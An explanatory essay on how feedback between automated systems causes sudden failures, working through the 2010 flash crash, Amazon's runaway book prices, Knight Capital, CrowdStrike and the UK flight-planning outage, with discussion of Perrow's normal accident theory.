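# Sudden Failures from Feedback Between Automated Systems, in Markets and in Public Institutions

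## How automated systems come to react to one another

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by more than 5 per cent and recovered within about half an hour. At the lowest point, shares in one of the 30 large companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average were 36 per cent below their opening price. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, studied that day's trades in the main stock-index futures contract. They concluded that the fastest trading programs made the fall worse by how they responded to heavy selling, but did not start it. Traders now call any very fast, deep fall in prices that largely reverses soon afterwards a flash crash.

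The programs involved in the crash belonged to separate firms and followed separate instructions, but they all read the same prices and changed those prices by trading, so each program's output became part of the others' input. Software is in a similar position wherever it acts on data that other software has produced, including in government offices that use programs to decide on benefits, taxes and permits.

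### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a system's output returns as its input, either directly or through other systems. In *Feedback Systems*, a control engineering textbook, Åström and Murray (2006) use "feedback" to mean that two or more systems are connected so that each influences the other. They warn that ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning works badly for such systems because the argument is circular, so engineers have to analyse the connected systems as a whole.

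A household thermostat is a familiar example of a feedback loop. Suppose it switches the heating on when a room cools to 19 degrees and off when the room reaches 21. If someone opens a window, the temperature drops, the heating comes on, and the room returns to its earlier temperature. The loop damps the disturbance, though it may not do so smoothly. A radiator stays hot for a while after the boiler stops, so the room can overshoot before it settles. Such delays are one reason a loop designed to steady something can make it swing back and forth instead.

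A microphone next to its own loudspeaker has the opposite effect and amplifies a disturbance. The microphone picks up a cough, the amplifier strengthens it, and the loudspeaker plays it back into the microphone louder than before. The sound quickly builds to a howl and stops growing only when the equipment reaches its maximum output. Turning the volume down far enough ends the howl, because each trip round the loop then returns less sound than went in. Engineers call the ratio of sound returned to sound put in the loop gain. The howl comes from the placement of the microphone and loudspeaker, so a technician who took the equipment apart would find nothing wrong with it.

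Åström and Murray count economies among their examples of feedback, since people and companies influence one another through markets. A fall in a share's price can set off feedback in either direction. Buyers who think the share has become cheap push the price back up, while owners who sell in response to the fall push it further down. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how the exchange operates.

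### How an electronic market works

An order book is the list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices on an electronic exchange. *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) reported that more than half of the world's financial markets used one. Older markets often relied on a handful of large dealers who published prices, and everyone else could only accept those prices or not trade. With an order book, any trader can post an offer. An offer that has no match on arrival is called a limit order, and it stays in the book until another trader accepts it or its owner cancels it. An order that trades immediately against the waiting offers is called a market order.

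The table below shows the buy orders in an invented order book for one company's shares. Suppose the lowest price at which anyone will sell is $10.02, and a pension fund sends a market order to sell 700 shares. The exchange matches it with the highest-priced buy order first and then works downwards.

| Price a buyer offers | Shares wanted | Shares the fund sells at this price | Shares still wanted afterwards |
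|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| $9.99 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| $9.98 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| $9.95 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| $9.90 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The fund receives $6,987, or about $9.98 a share, only two cents less than the best price on display when it started. But the best offer to buy has now fallen five cents, to $9.95, and every program that follows this share receives the new price.

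Now suppose a trading firm has a program set to sell 300 shares once the best offer drops below $9.97. The pension fund's sale has just met that condition, so the program sells 100 shares at $9.95 and 200 at $9.90, and the best offer falls to $9.90. Any other program with a threshold between $9.90 and $9.95 will sell next. The order book connects the pension fund and the trading firm, even though they may never have heard of each other and neither one's software refers to the other's.

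How far a sale moves the price depends on liquidity, meaning how much traders can buy or sell without moving the price much. Gould and colleagues note that liquidity is hard to define formally and borrow three measures of it from the economist Albert Kyle, who later co-wrote *The Flash Crash*. A market is liquid if buying and then promptly selling again costs little, if only a large order can shift the price, and if the price recovers quickly after a shock that carried no news. The invented book shows why the second measure matters. Without the offers to buy at $9.99 and $9.98, the same order to sell 700 shares uses up every remaining offer and leaves no buyer at any price.

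A trader who posts an offer can normally cancel it at any time before somebody accepts it. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) links the frequency of cancellations to complicated movements in the order book. The size of the order book at noon is therefore a poor guide to its size a minute later, particularly if the traders all have the same reason to cancel.

Many of the standing offers come from market makers, traders who stand ready both to buy and to sell and who earn the difference in price. In the invented book, a market maker who buys at $10.00 and sells at $10.02 earns two cents a share. The risk is that the price falls between the two trades. If it drops to $9.95 while the market maker still holds the shares, the loss of five cents a share equals the profit from two and a half such round trips. Gould and colleagues add a subtler risk, that the person on the other side of the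 trade may know something about the share that the market maker does not. Heavy selling increases both risks, and the obvious way for market makers to protect themselves is to cancel their offers.

Some exchanges used to limit that freedom. Kirilenko and colleagues describe how the rules of the older stock market required "specialists" to keep the order book and provide liquidity. Electronic trading blurred the line between market makers and everyone else. Kirilenko and colleagues studied the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Its market had no officially designated market makers.

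High-frequency traders had taken over much of the intermediary's work in that market. These are firms whose programs trade very often and very fast and hold positions only briefly. The term has no precise legal definition (Congressional Research Service, *High-Frequency Trading*, 2014), so researchers have to set their own criteria. Kirilenko and colleagues first selected accounts that traded heavily, ended the day with a net position of no more than 5 per cent of what they had traded, and kept their holdings close to that final level throughout the day. They then classed the most active 7 per cent of these accounts as high-frequency traders.

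The method picked out 16 accounts from more than 15,000. On 6 May those 16 traded over 1.4 million contracts, almost a third of all trading in the contract, but rarely held a net position of more than 3,000. Trading at that volume does not make a firm able to absorb a large sale, because a firm that aims to hold almost nothing must soon sell whatever it buys. The contracts keep changing hands until someone buys them to keep.

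The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that automated trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that studies showed some types might worsen periods of unusual stress. On a quiet day, programs that refill the order book after each sale damp small disturbances, but the same programs can stop refilling it when prices move fast enough to threaten their owners with losses.

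### Fixed rules, trained models and AI agents

Programs now place a large share of trading orders. Goehmann (2025), in *AI and the stock market*, cites estimates that they account for 60 to 70 per cent of trades, but does not say which markets the estimates cover. The programs' behaviour comes about in different ways, which affects how well anyone can predict how they will respond when prices move.

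A fixed-rule algorithm follows instructions that a person wrote in advance, like the trading firm's instruction to sell below $9.97. Many are meant to soften the effect of large orders. The chairman of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, testified in May 2010 that an investor chooses one with a few clicks on a drop-down menu, and the program then divides a large trade into many small ones to seek the best average price. The program behind the largest sale on the day of the flash crash was of this type, with a rule that tied its selling to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume. Anyone who has the code of a fixed-rule algorithm can work out how it will respond to a given price or volume, but can't tell from the code what that price or volume will be, because this depends on everyone else's programs.

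A trained model's behaviour is derived by a computer from past data, not written down as a rule by a person. Brokers, for example, use machine learning to estimate how far a large order will move the price and to split the order accordingly, according to The Trade's *Traders are turning to AI to manage market impact on large orders*, an account of research by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). ESMA also observed that this effect is notoriously hard to model for shares that seldom trade, since few comparable past trades exist. Crashes present the same difficulty, because the owner of a model trained on data containing very few crashes has little basis for knowing how it will respond to the next one.

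European supervisors treat a program as an algorithm whether a person or a training process produced its rules. The law firm CMS reports in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that ESMA defines an algorithm by what it does, as a computerised set of instructions or rules that sets at least one feature of an order autonomously.

An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. A fixed-rule algorithm or a model trained to split orders performs one task that its owner has specified. By contrast, an agent told to reduce a portfolio's risk might read the news, write and run its own analysis, and then decide whether to sell. Its owner may not have foreseen these steps, which makes its reactions to other systems harder to test beforehand.

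It is unclear how common such agents are in trading. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) presents a survey from the third quarter of 2025 in which 728 financial firms reported 836 uses of AI, most of them for support work such as drafting and data processing. Ten of the uses were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. Firms classed 17 per cent of all uses as agentic, but ESMA counts any language model with access to outside tools as an agent, and only a tenth of those systems, about 14, worked with a high degree of autonomy. The sample also leans heavily towards small firms, with 63 per cent having fewer than 50 staff, and more than two fifths of the firms came from Portugal or Malta. The survey is reasonable evidence that autonomous agents were rare among ordinary European investment firms in late 2025, but it is weak evidence about the large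 trading houses whose orders affect prices most. ESMA (2026) itself referred to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading when it announced its supervisory briefing that February.

Researchers have begun to study interaction between agents as a subject of its own. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) wrote that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare but already traded assets worth millions of dollars. They listed feedback loops among the dangers that arise when systems adapt to one another, and objected that developers test their systems in isolation even though the systems will soon have to interact. A test of the trading firm's program in the invented market would have the same flaw if it left out the pension fund.

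### Automated administration

In automated administration, software wholly or largely makes public decisions, such as those on benefits, taxes or permits. For example, a resident might apply online for a parking permit. A program checks her address against the register of residents and her number plate against the register of vehicles, takes the fee and issues the permit. No official sees the application unless she complains.

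Now suppose the program refuses her because software at another office has wrongly recorded that she moved away. One automated system has reacted to the output of another and the result is a mistake, but there is no feedback loop, because the error passes from the register to the permit office and stops there. A loop would require the refusal to come back as an input. That might happen if she parked without a permit, ran up fines she could not pay, and then applied to a program that refused permits to anyone with unpaid fines. Even then, the loop would affect only one person and take weeks or months to complete.

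The trading programs of 2010, by contrast, all read the same public price, reacted to it in fractions of a second, and depended on buyers who were free to leave. How does feedback between automated systems cause a sudden collapse when the same systems run without trouble most of the time? And do the conditions that make such a collapse possible in a market also exist in public institutions, or could they develop as those institutions hand more decisions to software?

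## What makes a failure a feedback failure

The loop gain, g, is the size of any disturbance after one trip round the loop divided by its size before. Suppose a share price falls by 10 cents, and programs that react to the fall sell enough to push it down another 5. The gain is 0.5. If it stays at that level, the next round of selling lowers the price by 2.5 cents and the one after that by 1.25, and the total fall approaches 20 cents without exceeding it.

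In general, a shock of size s leads to further movements of gs, g²s, g³s and so on. Call the total T. Everything after the first shock is g times the whole series, so T = s + gT, which gives

T = s / (1 − g)

A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles a shock, a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, and a gain of 0.99 multiplies it by a hundred. At a gain of exactly 1, every trip around the loop adds a movement as large as the original, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, every trip adds more than the last, and growth continues until something stops it, such as a trader running out of money or a person shutting the system down.

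The formula also covers damping loops, in which the reaction opposes the disturbance, as when buyers step in after a fall. In these loops, g is negative. With a gain of −0.5, an initial fall of 10 cents ends as a fall of about 6.7 cents. If g is below −1, the reaction is too strong, so each correction overshoots by more than the last and the price swings ever more widely.

### Why the gain changes

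In a market, the gain is the number of shares the programs sell for each cent the price falls, multiplied by how far the price falls for each share they sell. Suppose programs sell 300 shares for every one-cent fall, and the order book contains offers to buy 500 shares at each price. The gain is 300 divided by 500, or 0.6, so an initial fall of 10 cents grows to 25 cents and stops.

Suppose market makers become nervous and cancel half of those offers. The programs still sell 300 shares, but buyers now want only 250 at each price, so the gain rises to 1.2. The 10-cent fall leads to another of 12 cents, then 14.4, and after ten trips round the loop the price is down by more than $3. The selling programs have not changed. Their owners could have measured a gain of 0.6 on each of a hundred ordinary days and reasonably concluded that the arrangement was stable.

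The size of the shock also matters, because many programs act only when a price passes a threshold. A two-cent fall may pass no thresholds and a fifty-cent fall may pass dozens, so a long record of small shocks dying out is poor evidence that a large one will.

### The $23.7 million book

A 2011 feedback loop on Amazon is simple enough to check by hand. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Eisen (2011) wrote that a researcher in his laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

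Two sellers were offering the new copies. By following their prices, Eisen worked out that each used a pricing program. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price to 0.9983 times the second's, just low enough to be the cheapest. A few hours later, the second seller's program set its price to 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller, which had many good reviews, did not own the book and would have to buy the other copy if a customer ordered it. The higher price would cover that purchase.

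Each rule makes commercial sense on its own, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every round. Starting from an assumed $100, the price would reach $23.4 million after 52 rounds, close to the peak that Eisen recorded on 18 April. At one round a day, that would have taken more than seven weeks.

Eisen's figures fit this account well. The more expensive copy reached $3,536,675.57 on his second day of watching, and eight more rounds of price changes would bring it within $50 of the peak. The cheaper copy's price went up by two rounds between his first look and the next day, which still fits daily changes if he first looked before that day's update.

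On 19 April the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and the second seller's followed to $134.97. The second price was again 1.27059 times the first, so the second seller's program was still applying its rule. If the first seller's program had resumed its own rule, both prices would have started climbing again.

### Cutting the loop

The trigger, the event that starts a failure, was only an ordinary listing in the Amazon case. The case had an amplifying loop but no absorber, meaning anything that takes up a disturbance or stops it from spreading. Waiting buyers, spare computing capacity and staff with time to check can all act as absorbers. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the rise in prices, but Eisen observed that neither had a sanity check on its prices.

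Other failures have a trigger and lack an absorber but contain no loop. To tell them from feedback failures, it helps to ask whether the damage would have stayed small if the trigger had occurred and every system had kept running, but no system's output could affect its own later inputs. For the book, it would have. If the second seller's price had stayed fixed at $127.06, the first seller's program would have set its own at $126.84 and left it there.

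The cut must be on the return path, because cutting a one-way link can also prevent harm. In the parking-permit example, cutting the link between the two offices would have done so, but that link carried the error in only one direction. A failure can also be only partly due to feedback, since a bug may do some damage before a loop increases it.

### Bugs, shared faults and loops

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million through a faulty program. The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the program still contained a routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that stopped the routine once an order was complete, and did not retest the routine.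 In July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers. When trading began, a signal intended for the new code started the old routine on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders.

Knight's failure was caused by a bug that left its system without a feedback loop it should have had. Another part of the system registered that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the program sending them. Cutting outputs off from inputs would have made little difference, because the old routine sent orders regardless of prices and of what it had already bought. Knight's trades moved prices by more than 10 per cent in 37 shares, and other firms' programs may well have reacted. Even without their reactions, Knight would have ended up with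 billions of dollars of positions it did not want.

Knight's engineers briefly created a feedback loop of their own. They tried to stop the orders by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but this started the old routine on those servers too. An automatic limit could have contained the damage whatever its cause. The SEC found that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected the limit to anything that could halt trading.

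An update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to customers on 19 July 2024 disabled far more machines. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a new detection rule that required 21 pieces of data, when the software on each computer supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. Earlier rules and the company's tests had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software had never needed to read it.

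This was a shared fault, a single defect that disables many systems together without any feedback loop between them. An airline's computer would have crashed in the same way even if every other customer's had been switched off. A shared fault also differs from a correlated response, in which many working systems do the same thing at once.

Each machine, however, was caught in a loop in which it crashed, restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems were caught in reboot loops. If a computer had skipped the file after the first crash, its owner might have lost only a few minutes. The restart loop therefore accounts for much of the downtime, but so many computers failed because they shared the same fault. Releasing the update to a small group of customers first would have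 limited that number, and CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases.

A similar restart loop caused most of the disruption when the UK's flight-planning system failed on 28 August 2023. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traced the failure to a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris that passed over Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The code for Devil's Lake, DVL, is also the code for Deauville in France. The software confused the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. The main system then disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep bad data away from air traffic controllers. The backup took over, ran the same software on the same plan, and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

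Up to this point, the failure was a fault shared by two machines, and a restart might have fixed it. But a separate messaging system kept each flight plan in a queue until the flight-planning system confirmed that it had finished with the plan. It didn't confirm this one, so each time engineers reconnected the two systems, the messaging system sent the plan again and the flight-planning system shut down again. The panel found that both systems were working as designed. The disturbance returned at the same size each time, so the loop had a gain of exactly 1.

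Engineers first tried a restart after 27 minutes. Controllers still had stored flight data then, and almost two more hours passed before NATS, the air traffic operator, asked for restrictions on flights. If the offending flight plan had not returned, a restart would probably have ended the incident with little disruption. Instead, automatic processing stayed down for nearly six hours. Staff entered plans by hand at about 60 an hour, compared with the usual 700 to 800, and the failure affected more than 700,000 people. It was close to a metastable failure, which sustains itself after its trigger has gone, but here the trigger was still in the queue.

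The panel concluded that the system should have been able to set such a plan aside. NATS replied that the software could not tell whether one plan or many were at fault, so stopping was the safest option. That defence weakened when NATS later found in tests that the 2018 version of the software would have passed this plan to staff and carried on with the others. The 2018 version had a check that the manufacturer left out of a rewrite in 2021.

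The Nasdaq halt of 22 August 2013 is harder to classify. Trading in all Nasdaq-listed shares stopped after a failure in the system that combines price quotes from different exchanges into one feed. According to Nasdaq, as reported by Investment Executive, a rival exchange, NYSE Arca, had connected and disconnected more than 20 times, using up capacity with each attempt. As it tried to reconnect, Arca sent bursts of more than 26,000 quotes a second through each port. Nasdaq had tested the system to 10,000, and Arca's usual peak was below 1,000. The overload exposed a software flaw that kept the backup from taking over.

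If the overloaded system was dropping Arca's connection and each attempt to reconnect added to the overload, the two exchanges' machines formed a loop. If the connection kept failing because of a fault at Arca, the system simply received more traffic than it could handle. Nasdaq's explanation fits both possibilities. Records of whether the system slowed before Arca first disconnected would help decide between them. Nasdaq also had an interest in blaming a competitor. In Fox Business' *Nasdaq*, a person familiar with the NYSE's thinking countered that Nasdaq should have been able to limit the incoming traffic, which would have served as an absorber.

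Either way, a loop could explain only a small part of the lost trading time. In a statement issued the same day, Nasdaq said the technical repair took 30 minutes (reproduced in Mondo Visione, *NASDAQ OMX Issues Statement on the Securities Industry Processor*, 2013). The halt lasted 178 minutes, and for the rest of that time Nasdaq deliberately kept the market closed while it arranged an orderly reopening with other exchanges and regulators.

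### Perrow's normal accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general explanation of why failures like these take people by surprise. Four faults had occurred together at the plant. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have dealt with any one of the four alone. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow attributed such accidents to a combination of two properties.

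The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts of the system can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. Perrow's list of typical features includes feedback loops and shared components. The UK flight-planning failure fits this description. NATS engineers knew the messaging system and the flight-planning system well, but they needed the manufacturer's engineers, who better understood how the two connected, to find the cause.

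The other property is tight coupling, which means that the system has little slack. Its steps follow a fixed order, they can't be delayed, and there are few substitutes, so a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are easy to follow. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a dean can postpone or withdraw a bad decision. Perrow argued that serious accidents in a system with both properties will be rare but nobody can rule them out, and he called them "normal" in this sense. He classed welfare agencies, like universities, as complex but loosely coupled. That judgement depends on staff being able to delay or reverse a decision, and software could take away some of that freedom.

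Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, drew on 189 interviews with market participants and concluded that automated markets have both properties. They also found a gap in Perrow's theory, which mostly treats a system as sealed off from its surroundings, whereas a trading program's surroundings consist largely of other firms' programs. They argued that precautions that make one firm more reliable can make the whole market less stable under some conditions.

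Perrow was pessimistic about safety devices, arguing that they often backfire because they add complexity. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) raised the serious objection that the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, such as backup systems. Engineers can also simplify a system, loosen its connections or limit the consequences of a failure, and they need not foresee every cause to do so. Ships, for example, carry lifeboats even though nobody can list all the ways a ship might sink.

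The failures above mostly support this objection. The backup did not help UK air traffic control, as Perrow would have expected. But a maximum price on Amazon, a working trading limit at Knight and a staged release at CrowdStrike would each have contained the damage even if nobody had predicted the fault. The objection overstates the disagreement, because Perrow also recommended redesigning some dangerous systems to be simpler and more loosely coupled, though he doubted that companies would accept the loss of efficiency.

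It is also hard to say in advance which systems the theory covers. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, complained that its concepts are too poorly defined to settle this. Perrow's expectations were tested at the start of 2000, when many computers could not handle the new date. Cash machines, card systems and power plants failed in various places, but the failures stayed separate, and he concluded that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought". However, companies and governments had spent years preparing for that date, and their staff were watching for trouble.

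## The flash crash of May 2010 and the disappearance of buyers

Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, recalled in *Crash Cart* that worsening economic news from Europe had made traders in US markets nervous all day on 6 May, even before the crash. Volume was high, prices were swinging, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers.

The main official account of what followed is a joint study by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the US securities regulator. The CFTC released it on 30 September 2010. The staffs used early results from a study by Kirilenko and colleagues, who then quoted the joint study at length in the final version of their paper, published in 2017.

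### An order with no limit on price or time

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The press later identified the company as Waddell & Reed. It owned shares and sold the futures to offset possible losses, since a seller of index futures gains when the index drops. The company used a program with a target of selling 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly this completed the order.

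Traders like volume targets because they keep a large order from standing out. Using them assumes that a busy market has many willing buyers. When the same company had last sold on this scale, it combined manual trading with several programs that also took account of price and time. According to the joint study, the first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May.

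The table below shows how strongly the program's pace depended on other people's trading. The first two rows are based on daily volumes from Kirilenko and colleagues, spread evenly over a 405-minute trading day. The last row is calculated from the 35,000 contracts the program sold between 2:32 and 2:45, assuming it met its target.

| Period | Contracts traded per minute, whole market | Program's sales per minute at 9 per cent | Time to sell 75,000 |
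|---|---|---|---|
| Average for 3–5 May | 5,900 | 530 | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Average for 6 May | 12,600 | 1,130 | 66 minutes |
| 2:32 to 2:45 on 6 May | 30,000 | 2,700 | 28 minutes |

At the volumes of the previous three days, the program would still have been selling when the market closed.

### How resale sped up the selling

High-frequency traders, other intermediaries, long-term investors and arbitrageurs bought the first contracts. Arbitrageurs buy something in one market and sell it, or a close equivalent, in another where the price is higher. But the high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, so they soon had to sell. Shortly before 2:45:28 they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, meaning they accepted buyers' standing offers instead of posting their own and waiting. Prices fell considerably further as they sold.

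Many of the contracts simply went from one fast trader to another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the joint study found, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Nine per cent of 27,000 is 2,430. Trading that took about 200 contracts off the market could therefore have added as much as 2,400 to the program's sales target. (The true figure is probably lower, because a trade between two fast traders may count once for each of them.)

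This is a feedback loop. Suppose the program sells 100 extra contracts, and each changes hands *n* times, counting the program's own sale, before it reaches someone who keeps it. Volume rises by 100*n*, so the program sells 9*n* more contracts in the next minute, which makes the loop's gain 0.09*n*. If each contract changes hands five times, the gain is 0.45, and the 100 extra contracts eventually lead to the sale of about 82 more. If each changes hands 12 times, the gain is 1.08, and the selling accelerates without any further push. The published totals are not enough to calculate *n*, because many of the contracts that fast traders were passing around had not come from the program.

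But the loop between volume and sales cannot explain the whole crash. By 2:45 the program had sold less than half its order. It sold the remaining 40,000 contracts in the next few minutes, faster than before, while prices were rising. If the rate of selling had determined the price, the market should have kept falling.

The main difference was that far fewer people were willing to buy. By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace until then, the program alone could have filled them all in under half a minute. Sales had used up some of the morning's offers, and buyers had cancelled others or not replaced them. Each sale now moved the price much further than it would have at 2:32, and each fall gave the remaining buyers another reason to leave.

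Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012) provide independent evidence that something enlarged the effect of the sale. They compared the price falls in five stock market crashes with the predictions of a theory about how far selling of a given size should push prices down. The predicted and actual falls were broadly similar, but in two flash crashes, including that of 2010, prices temporarily fell further than predicted. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggested that selling quickly makes the temporary part of a price fall larger. Kyle also co-wrote the Kirilenko study, but this test does not rely on classifying traders or knowing which of them left.

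### Five seconds without trading

A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, so one such sale can trigger the next. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, had software that halted trading if a chain of stop orders would otherwise have moved the price by more than 6 index points, roughly half a per cent.

This happened at 2:45:28, and for five seconds traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then held the same kind of auction that it used to open the market each day, which collects the waiting orders and finds a single price for them. This keeps a large sell order from filling at lower and lower prices when few buy orders remain. Trading resumed at 2:45:33. Prices steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the drop.

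The pause lasted five seconds, which is a long time for a trading program. During it, programs had no new price falls to react to, the selling program had no new volume to count, and buyers could post bids without having them filled at once in a falling market. The timing is strong evidence that the pause helped, especially as the large seller had not finished. But we can't know what would have happened without it. The E-mini had fallen by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, and bargain hunters might have stepped in anyway.

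### Shares for a cent

The pause covered only the E-mini, but the selling had already been spreading to the stock market. Arbitrageurs bought E-minis as they became cheap and sold either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that holds those shares and trades like a share itself. This eased the pressure on futures and added to the pressure on shares.

Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved unusually far, so that staff could check for faulty data or growing losses. According to the joint study, some market makers came back with less attractive offers, and others withdrew altogether. Stopping was sensible for any one firm, but because many stopped together, sellers in some shares had almost nobody to trade with.

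An order to sell at the market price goes to the highest offer to buy, however low that is. Some market makers had to keep an offer posted at all times, and when they did not want to trade they posted one at an absurd price, such as one cent, that they never expected anyone to accept. Once the serious offers had gone, only these were left. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had been trading at about $40, briefly sold for one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40, including some purchases at up to $100,000 a share. Many of these trades came from small investors, including some whose stop orders forced them to sell as prices fell.

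Exchanges cancelled these trades afterwards, which protected the people who had sold for a cent. But the possibility of cancellation also gave buyers a reason to stay away. Someone who buys a share at $5 and sells it at $20 makes a profit only if both trades stand. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader has sold a share they do not own and may have to buy it back at $40.

Lack of information probably discouraged buyers too. In IESE Insight's *Market liquidity*, the economists Xavier Vives and Giovanni Cespa argue that a market can stop absorbing risk when traders cannot see how much others are buying or selling. Traders who see only a falling price cannot tell whether one fund is selling in a hurry, which would make the price a bargain, or everybody else has heard bad news.

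### Fast traders who did nothing unusual

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders caused the collapse by panicking. They used the exchange's record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identified the accounts on both sides. They chose which accounts to count as intermediaries based on their behaviour over the first three days, so that unusual behaviour during the crash could not exclude an account from the group. They called the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest, almost 200, Market Makers.

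The two groups of intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts net before or during the crash. Between 2:32 and 2:45:28, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Even if the intermediaries had started with no contracts and bought up to that maximum, they could have taken less than a fifth of the difference. Most of the rest went to traders who held larger positions, many of them probably arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time.

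Kirilenko and colleagues then looked at how each group's holdings changed from second to second as the price moved. In normal trading, when the price fell by one tick, the smallest possible step, High Frequency Traders sold about 31 contracts, net, in that same second, and Market Makers bought about 15. During the crash, High Frequency Traders sold almost the same number for each one-tick fall, but Market Makers bought only about one. Market Makers seem to have responded later instead, since the changes in their holdings over the following seconds roughly cancelled out.

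The fastest traders made the fall worse by trading as they did every day. They were quick to sell at a price that was about to disappear. On 3 to 5 May, they accounted for 55 per cent of aggressive selling just before the best offer to buy dropped, compared with 34 per cent overall, and they did much less of it once the new price was in place. On an ordinary afternoon this does little harm, because fast traders only have to cover the short time before a buyer such as a pension fund arrives and takes the contracts.

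On 6 May, others wanted to sell far more than these firms could hold. Each firm kept its holdings within its usual limits, which protected it but stopped it from buying more once it reached them. A test of any one firm's program could have shown it working correctly throughout. The failure came from the mismatch between the firms' capacity and the amount others wanted to sell, and no firm's program contained information about that mismatch.

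The finding that fast traders did not change their behaviour is weaker than it sounds, though. The data included only completed trades, so they would not directly show whether a firm had cancelled most of its standing offers. The price fall lasted 808 seconds, and the statistical model explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in the fast traders' holdings, so a real change in behaviour could easily have gone undetected. The limit on holdings is much better evidence, because it comes from simply adding up trades.

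*Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (2026) gives some support to this doubt. It applied a similar test to 148 sharp falls and found that designated market makers, who have formally agreed to keep offering to trade, did change their behaviour. The paper suggests that its larger number of events may explain the different result. If so, a single crash was too little evidence, though the two studies also looked at different kinds of trader.

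### Broken links between markets

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen emphasize the arbitrageurs more. When arbitrage works, a large seller of E-minis reaches buyers in other markets, because arbitrageurs buy the E-minis and sell SPY or shares there. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller depends entirely on buyers in the E-mini market. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, compared this with an earthquake, in which mild tremors arrive seconds before the destructive ones.

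Menkveld and Yueshen used a standard statistical method for detecting when a process leaves its normal range, and found that differences between prices that should have matched became abnormally large just before the fall. This happened both between the E-mini and SPY and among the trading venues for the 31 hardest-hit shares in the index. For the manufacturer 3M, prices on one exchange, BATS, diverged from those elsewhere right before the plunge. Yueshen wrote in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first.

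Menkveld and Yueshen also had the large seller's trading records. As the market recovered, the E-mini lagged behind SPY, and at one point a trader could in principle have bought E-minis and sold SPY for over 1 per cent more. Nobody closed this gap, which suggests that arbitrage had failed. Menkveld and Yueshen estimated that the seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million through poor prices, or about 2.4 to 5.6 per cent of the order's value. But the gap was widest after the low point, so it is better evidence of the seller's losses than of the cause of the fall.

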